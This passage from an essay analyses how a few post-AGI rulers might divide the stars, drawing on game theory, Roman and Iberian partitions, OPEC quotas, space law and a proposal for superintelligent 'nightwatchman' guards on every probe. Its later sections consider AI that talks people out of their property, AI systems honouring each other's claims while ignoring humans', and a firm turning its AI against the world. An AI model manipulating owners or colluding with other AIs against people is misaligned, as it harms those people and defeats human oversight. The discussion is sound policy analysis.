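|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.05% | 5 days |
| 1% | 50.5% | 7 weeks |
| 10% | 55.6% | 18 months |
| 20% | 62.5% | 3.4 years |
| 50% | 100% | never |

Even if war destroyed nothing, a logarithmic ruler with the same lead would not attack until he reached 98.5%, which would take about 28 years, or most of the time it takes to build the swarm.

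B can see the change coming. If he waits until the odds are 60:40 in A's favor and then splits the savings from peace equally with A, he ends up with slightly more than 40%. If he attacks now, he expects half of whatever survives. Attacking now is better for him if war would destroy less than a sixth of the endowment, and under the same condition A would later prefer war to his half. So either of two linear rulers can have reason to break the peace, and the one who expects to weaken has reason to attack first.

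If B's utility were logarithmic, he would give way instead. With half the endowment, he would rather hand over a tenth of his stars than run even a 0.25% risk of being left with a single star. A rival with linear utility who knows this can keep demanding a tenth of what remains, and after 44 rounds B has about 1% of what he started with. He never reaches a point where fighting looks better than one more concession. To stop the process, he needs some way to commit himself in advance, such as machines that defend a border whatever he tells them.

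Strength can shift for ordinary economic reasons. Trammell and Patel argue in their 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* that once machines fully replace human labour, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at that moment and saved most afterwards, unless governments tax capital heavily. They also expect larger investors to keep earning higher returns, because some investments have fixed costs. If one ruler's industry grows 11% a year and the other's grows 10%, the odds in this model move from 50:50 to 60:40 in 45 years.

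The balance of power can also shift unnoticed. One commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* imagines a power that slowly and secretly expands its mining and manufacturing in space until it is too far ahead to stop. The commenter also suspects that a much more intelligent AI on Earth could beat a weaker one with a whole Dyson swarm. Rulers who only counted one another's solar collectors would miss that advantage in intelligence.

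The rulers could schedule the renegotiation in advance. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that major new institutions lapse unless their members renew them. Its example is Intelsat, the US-led project behind the first global satellite network. The members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. The temporary terms helped to bring in countries other than the US, presumably because those countries hoped to get better terms later. Rulers who expected to gain strength would welcome a scheduled review, those who expected to lose it would fear one, and both could time their arming to the date.

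### Three divisions from history

Rome's division among three rulers is the nearest match in numbers. In November 43 BC a law gave Antony, Lepidus and Octavian joint supreme power for five years. They divided the western provinces, with Antony taking most of Gaul, Lepidus taking Spain and southern Gaul, and Octavian taking Africa, Sicily and Sardinia. After Antony and Octavian defeated Julius Caesar's assassins in 42 BC, they redrew the division at Lepidus's expense. When Antony's commander in Gaul died in 40 BC, Octavian took over his army and the province. A third division, made at Brundisium, gave Antony the east, Octavian the west and Lepidus Africa. In 36 BC Lepidus tried to claim Sicily, but his soldiers went over to Octavian and he lost Africa too. Octavian beat Antony at Actium in 31 BC and was sole ruler a year later.

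The Second Triumvirate's three partitions in 13 years ended with one owner, and each new set of terms followed a change in who controlled the armies. The case closely resembles a division among rulers of astronomical resources, because the three men needed nobody's permission and each could destroy the others. The big difference is that the legions could choose sides. Lepidus lost his position in a few days because his men deserted him. Machines that obey only their owner would remove the danger of desertion, though rivals who could hack them would bring it back.

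The Treaty of Tordesillas did far better. In June 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed on a line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde islands. Spain could claim new lands west of the line and Portugal those east of it, though neither knew what was there. The treaty called for a joint expedition to fix the line, but the expedition never sailed, and nobody could measure longitude at sea well enough to say exactly where the line ran.

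When both kingdoms reached the Moluccas, the spice islands on the far side of the globe, they disagreed about whose half the islands were in. In 1529 Portugal bought Spain's claim for 350,000 ducats, and the two agreed on a new line there. Spain later colonized the Philippines, on Portugal's side of that line, and Portuguese settlers pushed deep into the Spanish part of South America. In 1750 the two kingdoms replaced the division with borders based mostly on who occupied what.

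The Treaty of Tordesillas is the historical case most like a division of the sky. Spain and Portugal split unexplored territory by direction, in advance, and didn't fight a major war over it for two and a half centuries. But they had advantages that linear rulers might lack. They shared a church whose head could confirm the treaty, their royal families intermarried, and for 60 years they had the same king. Each also had more land than it could use, so many of the breaches were in places the owner hardly wanted. The treaty bound only the two powers that signed it, so France, England and the Netherlands ignored it, and the Dutch took much of Portugal's trade in Asia.

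The best-measured record of compliance comes from the oil exporters' organisation OPEC, which has set production limits since 1982. *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (Colgan 2014) found that its members together exceeded their limits 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009, by about 10% on average. Saudi Arabia at first cut its own output to offset the excess, from around 10 million barrels a day to under 3 million by the summer of 1985. It then stopped compensating and raised output, and the oil price fell by more than half within months.

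OPEC members also had a reason to inflate the numbers behind the quotas. In the 1980s several sharply raised their reported oil reserves while OPEC was discussing reserves as a basis for quotas. In 1990 Iraq accused Kuwait of overproducing and invaded, though Iraq also had other motives.

OPEC's total isn't fixed as the endowment is, because OPEC shares out sales each month and a member who cheats lowers the price for everyone. Members also got away with small excesses because punishing them was expensive for Saudi Arabia. Rulers would face the same problem with a rival who launched slightly more probes than he was allowed. OPEC's members had some advantages over these rulers, since they could estimate each other's output within weeks and respond within months, but they still overproduced almost all the time.

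### When a small floor is safe

After 36 BC Octavian let Lepidus keep his property and his office as Rome's chief priest, and Lepidus lived for more than 20 years. He was no longer a danger, and killing him would have gained Octavian very little. People living on a guaranteed minimum share would have to rely on their rulers reasoning similarly.

Suppose the floor is a ten-billionth of the endowment, or 10^10 stars out of 10^20, which is slightly more than one star for each person alive. A linear ruler who holds nearly everything else would lose on average by trying to seize it if the attempt carried more than about a one in ten billion chance of losing his own share. A linear ruler with a fifth of the endowment has less to lose, so he would accept a risk of up to one in two billion. A logarithmic ruler with half the endowment would refuse any risk above one in 230 billion, and a satiable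 ruler who already has enough gains nothing by trying.

The prospect of delay also deters him. Ord's figures imply that a year's delay in launching loses about one part in 5 billion of the endowment, so a ruler who held nearly everything would lose more than he gained if the seizure held up his launches by seven months.

Risks this small are easy to create. Suppose ruler B promises to attack anyone who touches the floor, and ruler A, who holds half the endowment, thinks there is a one in a million chance that B means it. If B would win half the time, A's risk is one in two million, which is 2,500 times more than he should accept. The promise can protect the floor even if B would be foolish to carry it out, because A only has to be slightly unsure whether B will. The protection disappears if A and B agree to split the floor between them.

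If a ruler could seize stars without risk or loss, nothing would protect the floor. The ten billion stars in the floor are about 4% of the Milky Way's, and a ruler with linear preferences wants them as much as any others. He would leave them alone only if he valued a star someone else holds at least as much as one of his own.

The protection also has to last. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance each century that some ruler could seize the floor safely, the floor would almost certainly be gone within a million years.

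A small holding can also be worth more early on than its share of the stars suggests. People live in the Solar System, which will be the only industrial base at first. A floor that reserved even 1% of sunlight, or put Mercury off limits, would deprive a ruler of part of the Dyson swarm he needed to keep up with his rivals. Ten thousand years later, the same floor would be trivial to him. The floor is therefore most at risk in the first decades, while the rulers are still racing.

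### Borders too far away to police

Once machines have settled distant galaxies, a ruler may not learn of an attack on one of them for millions of years. Forethought thinks any intergalactic government that relies on observing and punishing offences must fail, because neighbours who learned of a conquest would rather strengthen their own defences than send a punitive expedition. It cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, such as the voyage from England to Australia in the 19th century. Light takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star beyond the Sun.

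Delay matters less to a patient ruler than it might seem. Suppose A's machines conquer one of B's galaxies, 10 million light years from B's nearest settlement. The news takes 10 million years to reach B, and his fleet takes slightly longer to arrive. Those 20 million years are only 0.25% of the 8 billion years that a star like the Sun still has to shine. If B could then retake the galaxy with few resources, he would recover nearly all of its value. But A's machines would have had 20 million years to fortify it, and perhaps to burn what was there.

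Trades that depend on continued good behaviour are harder to enforce. Forethought gives the example of Earl on Earth, who agrees to run blissful minds for Andy in Andromeda while Andy runs copies of Earl. From that distance, Earl probably couldn't tell whether Andy's computers were running copies of him or something else. Even if he could, he would have kept his side of the bargain for 2 million years by the time he found out that Andy had cheated. An exchange of territory before launch avoids this problem because each side gets what it wanted at once.

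Strong defence would make policing less necessary. A linear ruler gains from conquering a galaxy only if the attack uses fewer resources than the galaxy is worth. If defenders could make every attack use more than that, borders would hold even after a large shift in power. No one knows whether mature technology favours defenders, and the rulers would have to settle on a division before finding out.

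The expansion of space will eventually separate rulers who hold different groups of galaxies. In roughly 100 to 150 billion years, travel between groups will be impossible, so an agreement between these rulers only has to last until then. Some galaxies are already too far apart. Two galaxies on opposite sides of the sky, each 9 billion light years away, are 18 billion light years apart. Even light can cross only 16.5 billion, so machines that settle one can never threaten the other. But gravity holds the Milky Way and Andromeda together permanently, so rulers who shared that group would stay within reach of each other.

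This gives two rulers a reason to divide the sky into two solid regions. Flipping a coin for each galaxy would give them almost exactly equal shares, but it would make them neighbours everywhere. If each took half the sky, they would meet only along the border.

### A guard on every probe

In August 2026 Forethought set out in detail its plan to put a superintelligent AI guard on every probe, which would remove the need for punishment from a distance. The guard is called a *nightwatchman*, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a government that only protects people and their property and enforces contracts. It would keep a decisive military advantage over the colony its probe founds, which might mean watching every large factory and every new AI built there. It would let no probe leave the colony without a copy of itself on board.

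The guards would enforce a short code against seizing other people's resources, creating vast suffering, and doing anything that could destroy the universe. The last rule would cover *vacuum decay*, for example, a hypothetical event in which a bubble of altered physics spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that someone could trigger it deliberately, which is a guess about unknown physics. A linear ruler has reason to fear this, because one reckless colony in a rival's territory could destroy his whole share. The guards could also check whether Andy was really running Earl's copies.

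The idea has several sources besides the supplement to *AI 2040*. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a separate version. An alignment researcher wrote it after a week's visit to Forethought, which doesn't endorse it. The researcher later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about something very similar in 2022.

Forethought's researchers list serious problems with their plan. A bad code could be nearly impossible to replace, so they would delay launches until people had thought hard about it. Surveillance would have to be fairly extensive, which would make the future less worth having for some people. Without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only the narrow code, the researchers would probably oppose the plan. They suggest that the guards could switch themselves off once galaxies had lost contact. Most lives might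 come after that point, and a disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to others. But nobody would be left to prevent suffering within each galaxy.

The guards would also have to be extremely reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures over the whole future to be far below one. With a guard at each of 10^20 stars, each guard would need less than a one in 10^20 chance of ever failing, if failures were independent.

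The guards' failures probably wouldn't be independent, because identical copies share the same bugs. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a hidden flaw. If every guard has the same design, there is a 1% chance that they all fail together. If ten designs each guard a tenth of the endowment, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one fails, but almost no chance that all do. When a failure loses only the stars under that design, both plans lose 1% on average. A ruler with linear utility would be indifferent between them, while one with logarithmic utility would strongly prefer ten designs. When a single failure could destroy everything, as with vacuum decay, both rulers should want one design.

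A reader of Forethought's proposal suggests finding such flaws early by multiplying people's resources by ten, looking at what went wrong, and repeating, instead of giving everyone a ten-billionth of reachable space at once. The reader counts about seven more steps before people would reach their full share of the Sun's output, all close enough to home for someone to fix mistakes.

### Who would control the guards

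Forethought expects legitimate authorities to update the guards' code, for instance after everyone votes for a new prohibition, but does not settle who should get a vote. That question is urgent if there are only five rulers, because anyone who can rewrite the code of a guard that dominates every colony effectively owns the endowment.

If the rulers could change the code by majority vote, a majority could dispossess the rest, as with votes on staged releases. Requiring unanimity would let any one ruler block an urgent correction. A code that nobody could change would remove both the majority's power and the single ruler's veto, but it would preserve every mistake in it. Linear rulers would probably prefer unanimity, since each stands to lose more from the others' control than he would gain from flexibility.

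The rulers would also have to build the guards without cheating. A linear ruler with a fifth of the endowment would stake all of it on secretly gaining control of the guards if the chance of success were above 20%. The five could each inspect the design with their own AI systems, but the ruler with the most capable AI could hide a flaw the others' systems would miss. Forethought thinks that AI systems with provably limited powers will probably be possible eventually. Such proofs would be especially useful to rulers who distrusted one another.

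The plan would appeal strongly to a ruler who is falling behind. After launch, his rival's growing strength would no longer threaten his galaxies, because the guard in each colony would be stronger than anyone else there. The leader would accept the plan only if the shares reflected his strength at the time. The guards would also have to cover the Solar System, where the rulers live. None of the five could become a singleton alone, in the sense that Bostrom and colleagues use, so they would have to create one together that could defeat all of them. They would have to do this before anyone launched, because guards sent later might never catch up with the first fast probes, as Forethought warns.

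The people on the floor could gain the most. If the original code protected their stars and nobody could amend that part, seizing those stars would no longer be riskless for anyone. The rulers would have little reason to refuse, since they would give up a ten-billionth of the endowment. A ruler who feared ending up among the losers like Lepidus would have a selfish reason to insist on this protection.

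### What the law says now

International law already forbids governments from dividing the stars between them. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 rules out "national appropriation" of outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. According to The Space Review's *The (not quite) definitive guide to the legal construct of “space resources”*, Article VI makes governments authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so a company's claim to a planet would count as its government's.

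The dispute is about extracted material. A 2015 US law lets private parties own resources they extract from celestial bodies, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Defenders of these laws compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where fishermen own their catch although nobody owns the water. The Space Review points out that ore, unlike fish, doesn't replenish itself, so whoever takes the minerals leaves none for anyone else. Mining a small asteroid could also mean occupying all of it, and a government that drove off a rival's miners would be acting like a sovereign. The guide still predicts that the permissive reading will win, because powerful states want it to. When the guide was published, Japan was the only country to have authorised a mission of this kind.

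At the scale of a Dyson swarm, the fishing comparison would leave Article II with little effect. A ruler could dismantle Mercury, owning each load as he dug it up, and end up with all of its material without ever having claimed the planet. He could acquire other stars the same way.

A ruler who controlled a government could also leave the treaty, since any party may withdraw on one year's notice, and no court could make him come back. The treaty might still provide a warning, because if every ruler had kept to it until then, the others would notice the first withdrawal while everyone was still in the Solar System and a response took only hours.

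### Would any claim survive superintelligence?

Trammell and Patel's forecast assumes that today's property claims will still count after machines have replaced human labour. In the public argument that followed in 2026, *On Owning Galaxies* argues that property has always rested on force. The Aztecs were rich but militarily weak, and the Spanish took their gold. Likewise, a chief executive with an AI aligned to himself wouldn't step down because his board had the legal right to dismiss him. Even a machine that respected the letter of the law could talk people into signing their property away. If there were many such machines, they might honour one another's claims and ignore ours.

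A commenter replied that property might survive because nobody gets the chance to abolish it. On this view, companies will keep training AI to follow a published set of rules, roughly those for a good remote employee, and superintelligent AI will inherit them. An executive who wanted the AI to serve only him would have to replace his safety team with competent loyalists and retrain every important model over several months. He would also need to avoid any whistleblowers and have a lead so large that no rival company or government could stop him. Money and ownership would then carry over because the people in charge are invested in them and there would be no time to replace either.

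Others in the discussion found this too reassuring. One pointed out that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing people loyal to him, and that others in a company may go along with a plan if its leader gives them plausible deniability. Another asked whether a whole company might turn its AI against the rest of the world, which would require no plot inside the company. The commenter's defence depends on many powerful people watching one another, and in a world of five rulers that safeguard has already failed. The value of old shares and bank balances would then depend on how far the five chose to honour them.

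The global, steeply progressive tax on capital that Trammell and Patel recommend has the same problem. They think it would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. A government strong enough to collect it from the richest owners on Earth could also cancel their claims, and one too weak to cancel them probably couldn't collect it. A commenter on *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* expects people to become much more open to redistribution once nobody can say that wealth rewards work. That could matter a great deal while governments still need their citizens' support, but it would have little influence on rulers who don't.

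The rulers' claims against one another have a different basis, because each ruler has machines to defend his own. The argument in *On Owning Galaxies* applies to these claims only if the machines stop obeying. In that case Lepidus is the right comparison again, since he lost his provinces and his power when his army followed someone else.
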